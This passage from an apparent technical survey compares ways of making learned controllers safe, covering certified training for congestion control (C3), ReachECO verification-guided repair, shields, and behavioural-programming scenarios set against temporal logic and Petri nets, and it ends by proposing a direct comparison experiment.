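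The evaluation used 18 artificial and 4 real recordings of changing link capacity. At each step, the verifier split the range of delays into 50 pieces and counted the step as fully certified if the property held for all of them.

| Property | Fully certified steps with C3 | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Do not grow the window at high delay | 50–66% | C3 has 2.2–3.6 times as many |
| Do not shrink it at low delay | 62–71% | C3 has 1.8–6.5 times as many |
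| Tolerate a 5% measurement error | 44–70% | under 5% |

C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay was also 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large buffers, while C3 used a comparable share of the capacity.

These certificates provide limited guarantees. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training encourages the network to satisfy the property but doesn't ensure that it will, and between a third and a half of the steps lack a full certificate for the performance property. Each certificate also covers only changes in the delay, with the other inputs fixed at their measured values. A step without a certificate may still satisfy the property, because the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones.

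An override could enforce the performance property at every step by capping the window at its previous value when delays are high and stopping it from shrinking when they are low. For this property, then, certified training mainly avoids the need for a runtime component and gives the network a chance to adapt to the rule. The robustness property concerns what the network would have done with slightly different measurements. Certified training can address this requirement, but overrides can hardly express it, because an ordinary scenario receives only the measurements that arrived.

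### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained controller that has failed a multi-step safety proof. Its repair method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite grid of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. The paper applies it to a kind of learned network that converts exactly into a logic circuit.

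ReachECO calculates, step by step, boxes that contain every state the system could reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, the method searches for other actions that would keep the system safe. If there are none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and searches for an action followed by a longer safe continuation. In the dead end above, it would go back to the first right turn.

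Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all, preferring actions close to the original ones. If it finds one, the changes become a patch to the circuit, and the method resumes the proof from the earliest step they affect. Kresse's team prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe for the stated number of steps, and that the method always stops, though possibly without an answer.

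In the main test, a car must not hit a slower one ahead. Some methods received a description of all states in which braking would already be too late, and others did not. The figures are averages over five controllers.

| Method | Given the "too late" states | Certified | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
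| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning with STLGym, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Fine-tuning changes weights that affect the whole controller, which explains the large changes in the last column. REASSURE, which adds a local patch to a ReLU network, changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but the verifier couldn't process the patched network. That network had also been safer to begin with.

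The other two tests had more complicated motion. For a spacecraft docking manoeuvre lasting more than 850 steps, ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes. Another was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. A car steering around two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed at the third step, and ReachECO changed 39 cells to complete it. Some of these cells may already have been safe, since the boxes contain states that the real car can't reach.

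Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a shield built into the controller. It also resembles a long list of Katz's override triples ⟨P, Q, α⟩, in which P is a cell, Q is "true" and α is the new action. The list adds almost no runtime overhead, but a person reading its 3,309 rules would learn little about why they are there. The older tool that repairs behavioural programs from counterexamples has the same drawback.

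An engineer would impose the turning rule this way by making the last move part of the state and counting "left after right" as unsafe. The published Turtlebot3 networks don't divide their inputs into cells, so the engineer would have to replace them with a different type of controller before using ReachECO. All the test systems also have few dimensions, and Kresse's team considers handling systems with more dimensions the most important open problem.

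### Are scenarios easier to write and read?

Advocates of behavioural programming say that scenarios match the way people state requirements. For the turning rule, the temporal formula is shorter than the scenario, and anyone who knows the symbols can read it. A small change makes the formula riskier. The Turtlebot3's own rule bans the opposite turn until the robot moves forward, and one might write half of it as

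G(right → X(¬left U forward)),

where U means "until". But in this logic "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually, so the formula obliges the robot to drive forward at some point after every right turn. A scenario that blocks LEFT until FORWARD occurs has no such side effect. Temporal logic has a weaker "until" for this purpose, but the author has to know about it.

Even experts make mistakes when writing scenarios. The printed training scenarios for Aurora and the Turtlebot3 both contain counting errors, although programmers miscount in any language. Newcomers also have to learn what a synchronisation point is, why a block overrides every request, and how two correct rules can deadlock.

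*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes another difficulty, which is that users often write specifications that are logically correct but too coarse for an agent to learn from. In one example, an agent has to pass through a middle region that includes a trap, a spot from which it can't reach the goal. The paper's tool analyses failed runs and narrows the region to exclude the trap. The paper doesn't measure how common the problem is, but there is no obvious reason why scenarios would be free of it.

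The most detailed comparison with another notation concerns Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. Elyasaf and colleagues compared their scenarios for the railway crossing with nets published in 1987 and 2016. They argue that Petri nets lead to mistakes because the modeller has to specify how the parts interact. In the 1987 net, for example, the barriers can go up after a second train has approached and then come down again before it enters.

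Extending the crossing to several tracks meant copying the scenarios for each track, whereas the 2016 net needed new connections and changes to existing ones. Adding sensor faults to the net as well had the side effect that a train that entered undetected while the barriers were up could not leave.

The behavioural program also had, on average, 80% fewer states than the full net, which makes model checking easier. With five tracks and no faults, the program had 275 states and the full net had 11,304. The net still had 5,798 after the researchers removed events that only coordinated its parts.

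This is good evidence that the published nets contain odd behaviour, but weaker evidence about the notations. The original work didn't list its requirements, so Elyasaf's team extracted them from its description and wrote scenarios to match. One of the three researchers, Gera Weiss, helped found behavioural programming. The team compared finished models rather than people at work, and a state count is a poor measure of how easily someone can read a program.

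User studies have reportedly measured how natural and intuitive behavioural programming is compared with other approaches. Such studies are the right kind of evidence for whether it is intuitive, but their results would only partly apply to learned controllers, because a beginner may find it natural to write "block the left turn" and still be unable to predict what a network will do instead.

Language models may make the effort of writing rules less important. They have already drafted scenarios that play Taki and helped to write the Connect4 agent. A person still has to decide whether a drafted rule is the right one, so reading and checking become the main work. Tools can help with both notations, since a model checker can search scenarios for deadlocks and forbidden sequences, and a synthesis tool can detect when no controller satisfies a set of temporal formulas. Winning at Taki doesn't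 show which notation leads a language model to make fewer mistakes, or which mistakes a person would notice.

### Which methods have met in the same experiment?

Each of these studies compares its method mainly with close relatives:

- Alshiekh's team compared shielded agents with unshielded ones.
- The verification-guided shield competed with a shield that was always on.
- Yang's team compared C3 with Orca and three hand-written protocols.
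- Kresse's team compared ReachECO with other ways of repairing a controller.
- On the scenario side, the Turtlebot3 study compared ordinary training, fixed penalties and constrained training, all with the same rules.

None of these experiments compares an override scenario with a shield on the same network, and their results can't be compared directly because the tasks, networks and rules all differ. Mapless Navigation would be a convenient setting for a direct comparison, since several of the same researchers have worked on both shields and scenarios for this kind of robot. They could test one network first with a set of collision scenarios and then with a shield, measuring collisions, deadlocks, changed actions and milliseconds per decision. They could also record how long an engineer takes to write the scenarios and to build the shield's model.
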